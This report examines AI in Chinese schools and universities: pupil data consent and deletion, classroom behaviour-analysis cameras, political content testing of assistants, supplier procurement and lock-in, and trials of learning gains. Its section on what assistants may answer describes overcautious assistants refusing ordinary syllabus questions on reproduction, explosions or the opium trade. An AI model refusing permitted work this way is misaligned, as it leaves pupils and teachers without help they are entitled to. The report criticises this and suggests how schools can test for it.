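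A public school may not need consent for all the data it handles, because the law also allows data handling that a legal duty requires. Enrolment records are an obvious example, but a school would find it much harder to argue that it has a legal duty to record every pupil's heart rate.

Consent can also be a formality. A parent who gets the form from the class teacher in a group chat with 44 other families may not feel free to refuse. A paper alternative for pupils whose parents refuse would give parents a more genuine choice. Guo and Feng found that some AI applications for schools collect more data than they need, protect it poorly, and do not clearly explain how they will use it or how long they will keep it.

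Learning companions may need separate consent from a guardian. Rules on AI that imitates a human personality took effect in July 2026 and cover services with continuing emotional interaction. China National Radio's education site (2026) reported that providers must get a guardian's consent before serving a child under 14 and remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use. The rules don't cover a mathematics assistant that only answers questions, but they probably cover a companion that remembers a child's worries and asks about them the next day, even if its supplier doesn't call it a companion.

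### Long records and the duty to collect little

The five bodies' aims suggest keeping student records for a very long time, though they do not use the word "lifelong". In clause 8, they want to evaluate the whole course of a student's learning, along with moral, physical and artistic development and practical work. A system that compares a pupil at 7 and at 17, for example, needs ten years of records. The regular updates planned for the National Education Big Data Center could add data from pupils' devices.

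Under the Personal Information Protection Law, schools and suppliers may collect only the minimum personal information they need for a stated purpose, and must normally delete it once they no longer need it. Keeping all of it in case it helps improve a future model, as a developer would prefer, does not count as a specific purpose.

A school may need to keep only a small fraction of the data that heart-rate monitors collect. Suppose a class of 45 has three 40-minute sports lessons a week for 40 weeks, and each pupil's monitor takes one reading a second. The system would collect almost 13 million readings a year. The teacher needs an immediate warning if a pupil's heart rate is too high, and perhaps each pupil's average for each lesson. If the system gives the warnings, saves the averages and deletes the rest the same day, it keeps only 5,400 numbers a year.

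A school can resolve most of the conflict between the April plan and the law by setting a purpose and a deletion date for each kind of data. Where the two still conflict, the school should follow the law, because it outranks a ministerial notice such as the plan.

### Cameras that analyse behaviour in class

In clause 7, the five bodies present classroom behaviour analysis as help for teachers and do not mention monitoring individual students, so the CSET translators' word "surveillance" goes further than the text. But a camera that records how a teacher asks questions usually films the pupils too, and the clause does not limit who may see the results or use them to judge people.

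Chinese schools have had disputes over collecting data on pupils for years. In 2018, Hangzhou No. 11 High School used cameras that scanned a class every 30 seconds and sorted pupils' faces into expressions such as happy or angry. The school defended the system, saying the images were not saved. In 2019, China Pharmaceutical University in Nanjing tried face recognition in classrooms to check attendance and attention. After a public outcry, Lei Chaozi, then head of science and technology at the education ministry, said it would restrict and manage the technology, and urged schools to collect as little student data as possible. The same year, local officials in Jinhua, Zhejiang, stopped a primary school from using headbands that were supposed to measure attention from brain signals.

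Camera monitoring still continued, and in November 2026 a dispute over it broke out at Nanjing University, which had upgraded 113 classrooms under a contract worth more than 31 million yuan. Wang Xuanhui (2026) reports in *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* that the tender included face recognition, headcounts and a "heads-up rate", the share of students looking up. One teacher had warned a class that the attendance data would affect their marks and could lead to their exam results being cancelled. Some students complained that nobody had asked for their consent.

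China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), from a website that archives and translates Chinese online debate, reproduces a screenshot from one lecture. It shows 95 of 159 expected students present, 70 students late, and a heads-up rate of 92.63%, or 88 of the 95. Either nearly three-quarters of those present came late or the software had the wrong starting time. Even an accurate count of raised heads couldn't distinguish a student reading the textbook from one looking at a phone.

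The university replied on 4 November that it had stopped calculating the heads-up rate, and denied any link between attendance and marks. It said the screenshot came from its Suzhou campus in May, and that the system did not collect or recognise faces "without authorisation". That wording would allow face recognition later if someone authorised it. The university still planned a trial of automatic attendance counts.

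*“只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头”* (China Newsweek, 2026) names Jiangnan University and two other universities that use similar systems, and reports that many places also track how many students sit at the front. Teachers face this pressure even without AI. At Wuhan University's School of Urban Design, attendance and heads-up rates make up 30% of the overall rating of classroom teaching. Teachers who rank in the university's bottom ten twice in a row lose their role as a course's main lecturer for the next term. AI would make such scores much easier to collect, for every lesson instead of a few inspections.

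He Tao's *大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控* (Yicai, 2026) reports that one university claimed attention rose 14% after it installed a classroom monitoring system. If the university measured attention by raised heads, students may have learned to look up without paying more attention.

These disputes ended particular uses, but Beijing Youth Daily (2026) noted after the Nanjing case that there were still no clear rules on what classroom systems may collect, who may see the data and how long anyone may keep them. The European Union, by contrast, bans emotion recognition in schools in most cases. A Chinese school that wants to stay close to the ministry's stated purpose could show the results only to the teacher, use whole-class totals, and delete the video after the teacher has reviewed the lesson.

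### What an assistant may answer

The CAC's security assessment also covers political content. Under the 2023 generative AI measures, services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. In 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee turned these rules into test requirements, which list 31 risks in five groups: political values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised uses.

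The supplier needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. Two further sets, each with at least 500 questions, cover questions the model should refuse and questions it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a supplier can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

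Filtering usually happens at several points. Software checks the pupil's question for banned words or themes, developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and another program checks the answer before or while it appears. A pupil who asks about Taiwan or the history of the Communist Party will normally get the official position. A question about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown will almost certainly get a refusal. Pupils may not notice when an answer leaves something out, so they can mistake a one-sided account for a complete one.

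Strict filters can also block questions from ordinary lessons. A supplier could lose its registration over a political answer but would face at most a complaint over an unnecessary refusal, so it has good reason to make its assistant refuse too often. The assistant might then decline a biology question about reproduction, a chemistry question about explosions or a history question about the opium trade. Teachers can find these problems by trying 20 or 30 such questions from the syllabus before they adopt the tool.

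In March 2026, eight government departments brought in further rules on online content that could harm minors, including 13 types that might lead them to copy bad behaviour. The rules bar providers of generative AI from pushing such content to minors. Developers also have to align the national education models with approved values, so political limits will probably be part of the models themselves as well as the filters around them.

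An assistant that passes the political test may still be a poor tutor. *M3-SafetyBench*, by Yang, Cheng and colleagues, assesses content safety and functional safety separately, with tests for both general use and education. A school should likewise ask for both the supplier's registration number and the assistant's error rates in the subjects the school teaches.

According to China Digital Times, the Nanjing system could flag "sensitive words" in class discussions, which extended content control to what people say. This feature is hard to present as help for teachers. A lecturer who knows that software is monitoring the class for certain words will probably avoid the subjects in which they come up, even if nobody reads the reports.

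### A checklist for schools

Schools outside Beijing should replace the Beijing rules with those of their own province.

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| The app is in the ministry's register, and the school has registered as a user | Ministry's app registration measures (2019) |
| The supplier has a current security level for the system pupils will use | Cybersecurity Law |
| The supplier has given the filing or registration number of the AI service | Generative AI measures (2023) |
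| School and district have both reviewed the app, and use is free and separate from marks | Beijing's education app rules |
| The planned use suits the pupils' ages | Ministry committee's guide to generative AI (2025) |
| A guardian has agreed for every pupil under 14 | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 31 |
| The school has a written assessment of the risks to pupils' data | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 55 |
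| Every kind of data has a purpose and a deletion date | Personal Information Protection Law, Articles 6 and 19 |
| Any collection of faces has a scientific, ethical and security justification | Beijing's education app rules |
| AI-generated text, pictures and sound have labels | Labelling measures (2025) |
| A named person checks the app regularly and handles complaints | Beijing's education app rules |

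## Which platforms and companies can supply these systems, and how they are bought

No single supplier covers digital textbooks, smart MOOCs and human–machine teaching. Even after the safety checks, a buyer usually has to deal with several companies, including some whose technology is hidden inside another company's product.

| Supplier | Main names | What the buyer depends on them for |
|---|---|---|
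| Textbook publishers | People's Education Press, Higher Education Press | The approved text and permission to use it |
| Course platforms | Chaoxing, XuetangX, China University MOOC, Zhihuishu | Courses, knowledge graphs and student records |
| Makers of classroom systems | iFlytek, Seewo, Kingsoft Office | Smart blackboards, teaching software and teachers' files |
| Model and cloud companies | Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek | The language model and the computers it runs on |
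| Telecoms companies and integrators | China Unicom, China Telecom, smaller software firms | Networks, and a single login for many applications |

A homework assistant might use a publisher's text, a cloud company's model and an integrator's login system. If it gives a wrong answer, each company can blame another. The school should therefore make the company it pays responsible for the whole service.

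### Publishers and course platforms

The People's Education Press and the Higher Education Press are state publishers under the ministry. AI companies can't replace the text that reviewers have approved, even though they can write new explanations quickly. That gives publishers a strong position in any deal, such as the one in which the People's Education Press's digital arm built a textbook agent with Yuanli.

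Some publishers also sell software. Beijing's May 2026 list of registered education apps includes several from the Foreign Language Teaching and Research Press, among them a testing app and separate teacher and student versions of its U校园 ("U Campus"). A university that gets both its English textbooks and its teaching app from one press has fewer contracts to manage, but may find it harder to replace one without the other.

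The Open University of China's *数字化学习资源建设动态追踪 第5期*, the digest of digital learning resources cited in earlier sections, profiles the four main course platforms:

| Platform | Background | AI products | Reach, according to the digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoxing | A company that began with digital books and other resources for universities | The Huiya education model, the Firefly teaching tools and a "super blackboard" | Over 2,000 public knowledge bases in preparation |
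| XuetangX | Founded by Tsinghua University | Rain Classroom and "knowledge engines" for subjects | Over 2,700 AI-supported courses |
| China University MOOC | Founded by NetEase and the Higher Education Press | Course recommendations, question answering, lesson planning and test writing | An important part of the national platform for higher education |
| Zhihuishu | A company that began with courses shared between universities | Knowledge graphs, agents and the Da Mingbai model | Specialised models with Harbin Engineering, Zhejiang and Tianjin universities, among others |

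The digest has no user numbers for any of the four. It gives revenue for the American platform Coursera ($196 million in the first quarter of 2026) but not for the Chinese platforms. A university signing a three-year contract should ask for the supplier's latest accounts, including its income from education, because a low price is little help if the company closes before the contract ends.

Chaoxing used to license its digital resources but now increasingly sells AI tools by subscription. Zhihuishu sells knowledge graphs and agents as separate products, so a university can commission a graph for one course without buying a whole platform. A subscription costs less at the start, but the university may lose the tools when it stops paying. It can keep the data from a finished graph if the contract says so.

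XuetangX also offers free training, which helps to promote its products. Its August notice, *关于举办2026秋季学期AI教学进阶季直播培训的通知* (2026), announced five evening sessions for university teachers, each with two half-hour talks by academics and 20 minutes with XuetangX's own staff, whose topics included the new functions of Rain Classroom 7.1. The notice cites the April plan by its document number, so a busy college office could mistake it for an official instruction. The talks may well be useful, but universities that attend still need to compare products.

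The Open University considers the university resources Chaoxing has built up over many years an advantage that technology companies can't copy quickly. For buyers, this is also a reason for caution, because a university that lets a supplier train models on its courses and student work is helping to build a product it will later have to pay for. The contract should either forbid such training or give the university something in return.

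### Classroom systems and the models behind them

iFlytek, a listed company known for speech recognition, sells the AI blackboard used at the mountain school in Kaihua. People's Daily reports that a partner school in Indonesia uses the same equipment in 13 subjects. It doesn't say who paid for either installation, so these are examples of use rather than proof of sales. Seewo, a brand of the electronics maker CVTE, is a major competitor in interactive screens and classroom software.

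In Zhejiang, Kingsoft Office worked with the province's education technology centre and the Hangzhou Iron and Steel Group to build a platform called "AI会学" inside WPS, the office software that many teachers already use. Chen Jie (2026) reports in *300个智能体协助备课,AI正在成为老师的“同事”* that the platform has more than 300 agents. When teachers log in, the software recognises their subject and offers the matching agents. They don't need a new account or much training, which probably matters more to them than having more agents.

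Huawei works mainly with universities. Xinhua reported that in March 2026 the company set up a laboratory with Beijing Institute of Technology that combines AI with robotics, law and chemistry. The laboratory trains students to use AI in their own fields, so it is only loosely connected to the three aims of clause 12.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance each have their own language models and rent out computing power. DeepSeek publishes models that other organisations can run on their own machines. Schools mostly use these models through another company's product. A buyer should ask which model the product uses and whether the supplier may change it without notice, since switching to a cheaper model could save the supplier money but give pupils worse answers.

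Universities also make models. Zhejiang University formed a consortium in 2023 and released its "Zhihai" series, with separate models for AI education, law, finance and accounting, according to Peking University's *Zhejiang University’s “Zhihai Series” LLMs for AI-powered Courses in Vertical Domains*. A university model may suit a specialised course better than a general-purpose model would, but a buyer needs to check who will maintain it after the research grant ends.

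### Chosen, contracted, sold or announced

Suppliers' websites tend to present every success in the same tone. A buyer can sort the evidence into four grades:

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry chose the product | Officials preferred it to other candidates | The criteria, and whether the current version is the one they chose |
| A public body signed a contract | Someone agreed to pay for it on stated terms | Whether it works well |
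| The company sells it | A school can order it | Whether anyone has |
| The company announced it | The company wants attention for it | Almost everything else |

The ministry's choice should be the easiest grade to verify, but the best-known example, its 2025 selection of 23 education models and 14 subject models, is hard to check. In Chen Quan's account, Zhou Dawang presented the selection as part of a programme to show how schools and universities could use such models, but did not name the models or their owners, or give the selection criteria. A supplier that claims to be on the list should be able to show an official notice with the name and version of its model.

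Other official honours are easy to confuse with this selection. In March 2026, the ministry's higher education department chose Central China Normal University's "Shishuo" model, which helps to train teachers, as a typical case. According to the university's *"Shishuo Large Model" Selected as a Typical Case* (2026), this was in the third batch of "AI + higher education" cases, a separate exercise. Zhejiang's platform inside WPS appears in a collection of cases from the World Digital Education Alliance, not the ministry.

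The model that TAL, a large tutoring and education technology company, made with Beijing Normal University could cause even more confusion. TAL's *The first foundational education large-scale model* names the university's partner unit as the "Ministry of Education Engineering Research Center for Intelligent Technology and Educational Applications", but that title doesn't show that the ministry selected the model. The guidance came from Beijing's education commission, which lists the model in its marketplace for AI applications. TAL reports that more than 60 schools in two districts have begun to try it. This is better evidence than an announcement alone, but a trial may be free and end without a purchase.

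Signed contracts are more informative because they give dates, duties and often prices. In August 2026, Chaoxing's Henan company signed a three-year contract with Jiyuan Vocational and Technical College for a smart teaching system. In Shanghai, a China Unicom company is managing the "digital base" that connects schools' systems, under a 3.829 million yuan contract that runs from April 2026 to March 2027. Other colleges can use such contracts to compare what suppliers promise, though neither contract proves that students learn more.

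Beijing's app list doesn't show how many schools pay for each app. The evidence for the AI agent "Feixiang Teacher" is weaker. At the World Digital Education Conference in May 2026, it turned a one-sentence request into an interactive 3D model of drone flight with five flight modes. People's Daily says it is popular with quite a few teachers but gives no number. Buyers should treat the agent as a promising demonstration until they have seen a contract or spoken to paying schools.

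### What the suppliers' figures measure

XuetangX's figure of 2,700 AI-supported courses doesn't measure results, and the digest cites no trial behind it. The Open University describes an approach that combines a language model, a search engine and teaching applications, but doesn't say how much AI a course needs to count as AI-supported. A course with only a chatbot could count the same as one with a full set of adaptive exercises.

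XuetangX's training notice gives a more specific example from Beihang University, where a smart course in mathematical analysis has run for eight rounds since 2022 and reached over 20,000 students. The average of about 2,500 students per round shows that the course can operate at scale. But a compulsory mathematics course would reach thousands of students even without AI, so the number isn't evidence that they liked it or learned more.

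iFlytek's claim is about time. In August 2026, Nie Xiaolin, a co-founder of the company, said that its new teaching agent, Sparklight, saves each teacher four to seven hours a week. Nie also said that it raises the efficiency of lesson preparation by more than 60% and cuts routine administrative work by 60–80%. Xinhua attributes the figures to "trial data" but doesn't report how many teachers took part, how long the trial lasted, or whether anyone compared them with teachers who didn't have Sparklight.

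The percentages are also ambiguous. Suppose a teacher spends eight hours a week on preparation and three on administration. If "60% more efficient" means preparing 60% more lessons per hour, preparation falls to five hours, and the teacher saves 4.8 to 5.4 hours in total, including the time saved on administration. If it means 60% less time, the total saving is 6.6 to 7.2 hours. Both readings roughly fit iFlytek's claim, but a teacher who starts with four hours of preparation and one of administration would save only about two to three hours. A school should measure its own teachers' workload before budgeting with iFlytek's figure.

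Chen Jie reports that Huang Xiaofang, an English teacher in Zhejiang, used to need two hours to prepare a set of slides and now needs ten minutes. People's Daily gives slightly more than ten minutes for teachers at the same school. This saving is believable for finding pictures and arranging pages. Neither report mentions time spent checking the slides, and one teacher's experience is a weak basis for a provincial forecast.

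These claims could all be true. To support them, a supplier could publish the number of teachers involved, their hours before and after, and the time they spent correcting the AI system's work. The buyer could also write the claimed saving into the contract and pay less if the saving in a trial in its own schools is much smaller.

### How schools and education authorities buy

The cheapest option is to use the free tools on the national platform. A school doesn't have to go through procurement to use them, but it still has to train its teachers.

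For a large purchase, public bodies often hold an open tender (公开招标). The buyer publishes its requirements and scoring rules, and any eligible company may bid. In a competitive consultation (竞争性磋商), the buyer discusses the work with suppliers before they make their final offers. This method can suit a project whose details are hard to fix in advance. In single-source buying (单一来源), the buyer negotiates with one supplier and has to justify why no other supplier is suitable.

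The Shanghai Institute of Teacher Education used three purchasing methods in 2026. It held an open tender for its teaching software, with a limit of 17 million yuan. It held a competitive consultation for an online platform where teachers study their subjects together, with a limit of 1.196 million yuan. This consultation was the second attempt, probably because too few suitable suppliers responded to the first. The institute also proposed buying broadband from China Telecom as a single source, for up to 1.567 million yuan.

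Together with the China Unicom contract, these purchases total up to 23.6 million yuan, not counting the June tender for technical support of the city's education platform. Estimating what AI-assisted teaching costs Shanghai therefore means adding up several contracts and deciding how much of the spending on general items such as broadband to include.

Under these contracts the institute mostly buys services. It pays a company to run them for a fixed period, often less than a year, instead of buying software and hiring people to maintain it. This fits clause 14 of the April plan, which supports buying services, but it also means the institute must find the money again every year to keep them running.

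### What Shanghai asked for in its 17 million yuan tender

The institute opened the tender for teaching software on 28 May 2026 and gave companies three weeks to bid. It wanted one supplier to join existing products into a single service with three assistants, one each for preparing lessons, teaching and homework. The project had started in late 2022 and already had 500,000 users. The new supplier would have to serve over 800,000 regular users in more than 1,600 schools and allow about 1.5 million people to log in.

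Shanghai requires the supplier to connect at least five subject applications and one content platform, covering over 50 combinations of subject and school stage. The plans include a pinyin agent for young children and an agent that balances chemical equations. The supplier must also convert the publishers' textbooks for the web in their original layout and link them to videos and exercises. Shanghai is therefore buying copies of textbook pages with added links, which are much easier to produce than textbooks designed for the screen.

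Some of the technical requirements are surprisingly low for a service in regular use across the city. The student side of the teaching assistant must support at least 50,000 pupils online at once. With 40 pupils to a class, that is 1,250 classes, or fewer than one per school, so a system that met only the minimum could run out of capacity if every school used it with one class at the same time.

The storage requirement, by contrast, is very large. Each teacher gets 500 gigabytes and each pupil 50. If 100,000 of the 800,000 users were teachers, the full allocation would be 85 million gigabytes. Even if the supplier spent the entire 17 million yuan on storage, it would have 0.20 yuan per gigabyte for the whole contract. Bidders presumably expect most users to fill only a small part of their space.

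The supplier also needs at least 46 staff, including 18 for customer service. Assuming each costs 15,000 yuan a month, employing all 46 for eight months would cost 5.5 million yuan, about a third of the maximum price, so the people who answer teachers' questions may cost more than the AI.

Only small and medium-sized companies could bid, and they could not form a consortium or subcontract. For software, this excludes companies with at least 300 staff and annual revenue of at least 100 million yuan, and any firms they control. A small integrator may be able to include a large technology company's products with permission, but it is unclear whether this is allowed, because the institute also requires small and medium-sized companies to carry out all the services.

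Another condition could reduce competition. Bidders need a letter from each application's maker authorising them as its only partner for the project. If the maker of a mathematics application backs one bidder, the others have to find a different application, even if teachers already like the first one.

### How the institute scored the bids

| What the bidder gets points for | Points |
|---|---|
| Price | 10 |
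| Security and quality certificates | 4 |
| Similar contracts in the past three years | 6 |
| Understanding of the project | 6 |
| Plan for joining up and supporting the services | 18 |
| Plan for the three assistants and their content | 5 |
| Plan for data displays and lesson analysis | 5 |
| Plan for an outside security test | 2 |
| Management, staff, safeguards and emergency plans | 36 |
| Service promises | 8 |

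Price counts for very little in the scoring. The lowest bidder gets 10 points, and the others get 10 times the lowest price divided by their own. If one company bids 13.6 million yuan and another bids 17 million, the higher bidder still gets 8 points and can make up the difference by showing two more past contracts. A company that bids below 7.65 million yuan, 45% of the price limit, has to justify its price. This makes it harder to win with an unrealistically low offer and raise the price later.

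Price carries little weight in the scoring, and the other points are a poor measure of quality. Experts award 72 of the 100 points for written plans, and bidders don't have to demonstrate their products. A company can do well by describing every item in detail. The plan for the assistants that teachers and pupils will use is worth only 5 points. The scoring rules are also inconsistent about staffing, which is worth up to 15 points even though a team that meets every condition gets only 12.

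The institute could have given some of the 36 points for management and staffing to a test of the products instead. For example, teachers in five subjects could each prepare 20 questions from their textbooks, put them to every bidder's assistant and mark the answers without knowing which bidder's product had produced them. This would take a few days, and the buyer would learn more from it than from another page about management procedures.

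The acceptance targets have a similar weakness. The service must be down less than 1% of the time and reach more than 95% of the trial schools and over 800,000 users. At least 90% of users in the trial districts and schools must be satisfied, based on evidence the supplier provides. The institute requires usage statistics to be exact but sets no maximum error rate for the assistants' answers.

The payment schedule also weakens the buyer's position. The supplier receives half the money after it delivers its plans and the other half in November 2026, after an interim check, but the service runs until 15 March 2027. For the last four months, the institute holds only a bank guarantee for 10% of the price, at most 1.7 million yuan. Withholding a larger final payment until teachers have used the service for most of the school year would be safer.

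### What the service costs per user

The winner and final price don't seem to be readily available to the public, so the exact cost per user is unknown. The limit gives a ceiling:

| Measure | Calculation | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|
| Per regular user | 17 million ÷ 800,000 | 21.25 yuan |
| Per person who can log in | 17 million ÷ 1.5 million | 11.33 yuan |
| Per school | 17 million ÷ 1,600 | 10,625 yuan |

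These figures cover roughly eight months, because the contract could hardly start before July. A full year at the same rate would cost about 32 yuan per regular user. The figures exclude tablets, school networks, teachers' time and the city's other contracts. China Unicom's work on the digital base would add almost 5 yuan per regular user.

The cost per user probably depends more on the number of regular users than on any discount. If only 200,000 people used the service in a typical month, the same 17 million yuan would come to 85 yuan per user. Another city should therefore ask Shanghai for its number of monthly active users before copying the budget.

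### Lock-in and the export of data

Lock-in means that a buyer stays with a supplier because leaving would cost too much. The Shanghai institute's broadband notice is an unusually clear example. China Telecom has supplied the institute since it was founded, and the institute's network layout follows the company's. Switching supplier would mean moving equipment, adjusting cables and giving up 128 internet addresses used by the systems for pupil records and admissions. An expert panel agreed that no other supplier was suitable.

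AI systems can make it even harder for a buyer to switch suppliers because they accumulate material. According to Xinhua, iFlytek's Sparklight adapts to each teacher's style and builds a personal library of resources. Teachers have used it to create a virtual experiment for measuring the height of a bell tower and a 3D model of the Earth's layers. After two years, a teacher may have dozens of such items that work only on iFlytek's platform. Zhejiang's agents could have the same effect if teachers' habits and files come to depend on WPS.

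The supplier can take advantage of this when the contract ends. Suppose a college has 200 courses and moving each one would take ten hours of staff time. At 200 yuan an hour, changing supplier would cost 400,000 yuan. The current supplier could raise its renewal price by almost that much before moving became cheaper.

Jiyuan's contract with Chaoxing allows for such a price increase, because the two sides will negotiate any renewal at the market price at the time. If the college leaves, Chaoxing keeps the original data for six months, but the clause doesn't specify a format for handing them over. If the three years run from the signing date, storage ends in February 2030. A student who starts a three-year programme in September 2027 would still be at the college then, so the college would need to export that student's records before storage ends.

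The contract does protect the college in other ways. Updates are free during the three years, and Chaoxing must respond to any fault within an hour and fix it within 24 hours. These terms are useful for daily operation, but they don't help a college that wants to leave.

Shanghai's terms are better on this point. The institute owns what the supplier creates during the service. Lesson plans, slides and exercises must be in common formats, and applications must support xAPI, a standard for recording learning activity, such as a pupil answering question 12 correctly at 10:15. The supplier must also promise to keep providing the service after the contract ends until the next supplier has signed. The contract ends during the spring term, so this could prevent a sudden loss of service during lessons.

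But ownership has limits. Shanghai may own a lesson that a teacher made in an application, while another company owns the application that opens it. An xAPI record also contains only what the software reports, and may omit how it decided that a pupil was weak at fractions. A contract should therefore specify each kind of material separately:

| Material | What the buyer should receive |
|---|---|
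| Lessons and exercises | Editable files, with answers and media |
| Knowledge graph | A table of all points and links |
| Student activity | Dated records, with a secure way to match them to students |
| Student profiles | The conclusions and the rules behind them |
| Agents | Their instructions and source texts |

The buyer should test the export before making the final payment. It could export one course and the records of ten test accounts, then ask another supplier to open them. If the exercises arrive without their answers, the problem will cost much less to fix before the first supplier has been paid in full.

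### When a free tool is good enough

Companies that sell lesson plans or exercises compete with the free tools on the national platform. This could get harder if the ministry delivers the national models it has promised. Some suppliers will probably lower their prices, and others may drop products that no longer make money. A school with a three-year subscription could then be paying for something other schools get free, or for a product the company has stopped improving.

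Suppliers can still charge for work that a national website doesn't do well, such as adapting exercises to a province's examinations, connecting a school's existing systems, repairing devices and providing phone support. Shanghai's tender offers some support for this, since its scoring gives far more weight to integration and staff than to the assistants' functions. Small rural schools may need this help more than large city schools but have less money to pay for it.

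A buyer should compare a paid product with the free one. Suppose the national tool saves a teacher 30 minutes a week and a paid agent saves 35. The extra five minutes add up to just over three hours in a 40-week school year. If a teacher's time is worth 200 yuan an hour, the paid agent adds about 670 yuan of value per teacher, so a yearly subscription would be good value at 300 yuan but not at 1,000. If the seller compared its agent only with work done by hand, the saving would look seven times as large.

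Free tools carry risks. Schools have no contract guaranteeing that faults on the national platform will be repaired within 24 hours, and the ministry may change or remove a tool. Commercial products that are free during a trial may become expensive once teachers rely on them. Before teachers start using such a product, the school should get the post-trial price in writing and check that teachers can download their work.

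It makes sense for most schools to try the free national tools for a term, list what teachers still can't do, and buy only what fills those gaps. A one-year contract with a fixed renewal price is better for these purchases than a long subscription, because the national tools may fill some of the gaps by the following year. A longer contract makes more sense for blackboards and networks, which a school can't replace every year.

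## How to test whether students learn more

To find out whether pupils learn more with an AI system, a school has to test them without AI and compare their results with those of similar pupils who did not have the system. Knowing that pupils use the system, enjoy it and finish their homework faster is not enough. Very few comparisons of this kind come from Chinese schools, so much of the evidence comes from other countries or from universities.

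### What usage and satisfaction leave out

Usage records show what students did on a platform, but not whether they learned more. A student who asks an AI teacher ten questions may be curious or completely lost, and the number of questions doesn't distinguish between the two. Yu and colleagues drew on more than 100,000 learning records for their first account of Tsinghua's agent-taught courses, and rightly called the work preliminary.

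Enjoyment is also a poor guide to how much students learn. In *Comparing human-made and AI-generated teaching videos* (2025), Netland, von Dzengelevski and colleagues showed 447 adults in the United States four short videos on management. University staff had made two of them, and AI tools had produced the other two using a digital copy of the teacher. Viewers rated the human-made videos slightly higher, at 4.17 out of 5 against 4.03. In the exam afterwards, they answered an average of 1.24 out of three questions correctly on each human-made video and 1.23 on each AI-made one. The correlation between enjoyment and exam score was −0.02, which is practically zero.

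For a MOOC team, the time saved is a more useful result than the equal scores. AI-made videos took three to four hours to make on average, compared with 16 to 28 for human-made ones. But everyone in the experiment watched videos and nobody took a test beforehand, so the equal scores could mean that both kinds taught people equally little. The videos lasted about three minutes each, and the viewers were paid online workers with no course to pass. The results exclude more than half of the 955 people recruited, because they didn't finish or failed attention checks.

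Hours saved also don't show whether students learn more. For pupils, saved time can even mean less learning, because one who finishes an exercise early may have skipped the thinking.

### Why pupils must take the test without AI

Homework grades can improve even when students learn less. According to DigiconAsia's *AI homework shortcuts linked to lower test scores in China study* (2026), Chinese secondary pupils who used AI to finish assignments faster got better homework grades but did worse over time in exams without AI. The results differed between subjects.

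The study seems to have followed more than 25,000 pupils in years 7 to 12 for 30 months. The share who reported using AI rose from almost none in 2022 to around 80% by June 2025. The researchers used differences in when pupils started, which is better than comparing users with non-users on a single date. But the pupils chose when to start, and some may have turned to AI because they were already falling behind.

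*What's Old Is New* (2026) describes the same problem in university courses, where students can now get higher homework scores without learning more. Lepp (2027), in *Understanding Generative AI Use in Programming MOOCs*, found no significant link between how often learners in two Estonian courses used AI and their test scores. This result is hard to interpret because the learners took the tests at home without supervision, and the average score was about 9.8 out of 10, which is too high to show who learned more.

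A useful test therefore takes place in person, on paper or on locked-down computers. It needs questions that pupils haven't practised with the AI system, and enough difficult ones that few pupils get everything right.

### The chatbot that raised practice scores and lowered exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. About 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics in one of three groups. One group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards so that it guided pupils through the steps instead of giving them the answer. The third had no AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

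| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

If the pupils without AI had averaged 60 marks in the exam, a 17% lower average would be about 50. Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse on their own.

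GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed the harm. Pupils who used it more than doubled their practice scores but did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised without AI. A supplier that published only the practice scores would make the product look much more effective than it was.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reports that the pupils with AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about their own learning. Surveying the pupils on whether AI helped them learn would therefore have produced the wrong answer.

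FutureEd, an education think tank, reports that a researcher on the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* fears students are relying on AI to do their thinking in writing and science as well as in mathematical word problems.

### The trial with 7,200 students

The strongest evidence that AI can raise exam scores was published in November 2026. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,200 students in 55 classes over three terms, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Each of the 42 instructors designed an AI tool for their own course, with technical help, instead of using a standard one. They described the tool in writing before knowing which group the class would be in.

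The researchers grouped classes by subject and level, then randomly assigned some to get their AI tool at once and the others to wait a term. They compared each class's exam scores with scores from the same instructor's earlier classes. Suppose the average rose from 70 marks to 75 in the classes with AI, and from 68 to 70 in the waiting classes. The estimated effect of AI would be 5 − 2 = 3 marks. This method keeps lasting differences in course difficulty, and changes that affect every class, from distorting the estimate.

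The instructors came up with 33 kinds of tool, which the researchers sorted by purpose. Most classes used several.

| Purpose | Classes, out of 30 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and understanding course material | 25 | An assistant that explains homework questions and deadlines |
| Coaching through questions | 19 | A tutor that holds back the final answer |
| Practice and exam preparation | 18 | A generator of new practice problems |
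| Role-play | 8 | A sceptical investor who questions a student's model |
| Simulation | 8 | A business game with repeated planning decisions |
| Reflection and relevance | 6 | A mentor that links the course to a student's career plans |
| Learning to check AI | 5 | A hunt for errors in an AI system's work |

Students with the tools scored higher in supervised exams taken without AI. The gain was 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analysed individual students and 0.26 when they analysed class averages. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, were 12 marks, these gains would be about four and three marks. A student in the middle of a group of 100 would overtake roughly ten to thirteen others.

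Li and colleagues compare their estimated gain with a median of 0.10 for randomised trials in schools and an average of 0.47 for active learning in university science. But the 95% range for their class averages runs from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true gain could be negligible or very large.

Engagement and satisfaction did not change detectably. In a separate survey, students who said the AI tools had improved the course outnumbered those who said the tools had made it worse by 16 to 1, yet the ordinary course evaluations stayed flat. A university that relied on those evaluations would have missed the gain in learning.

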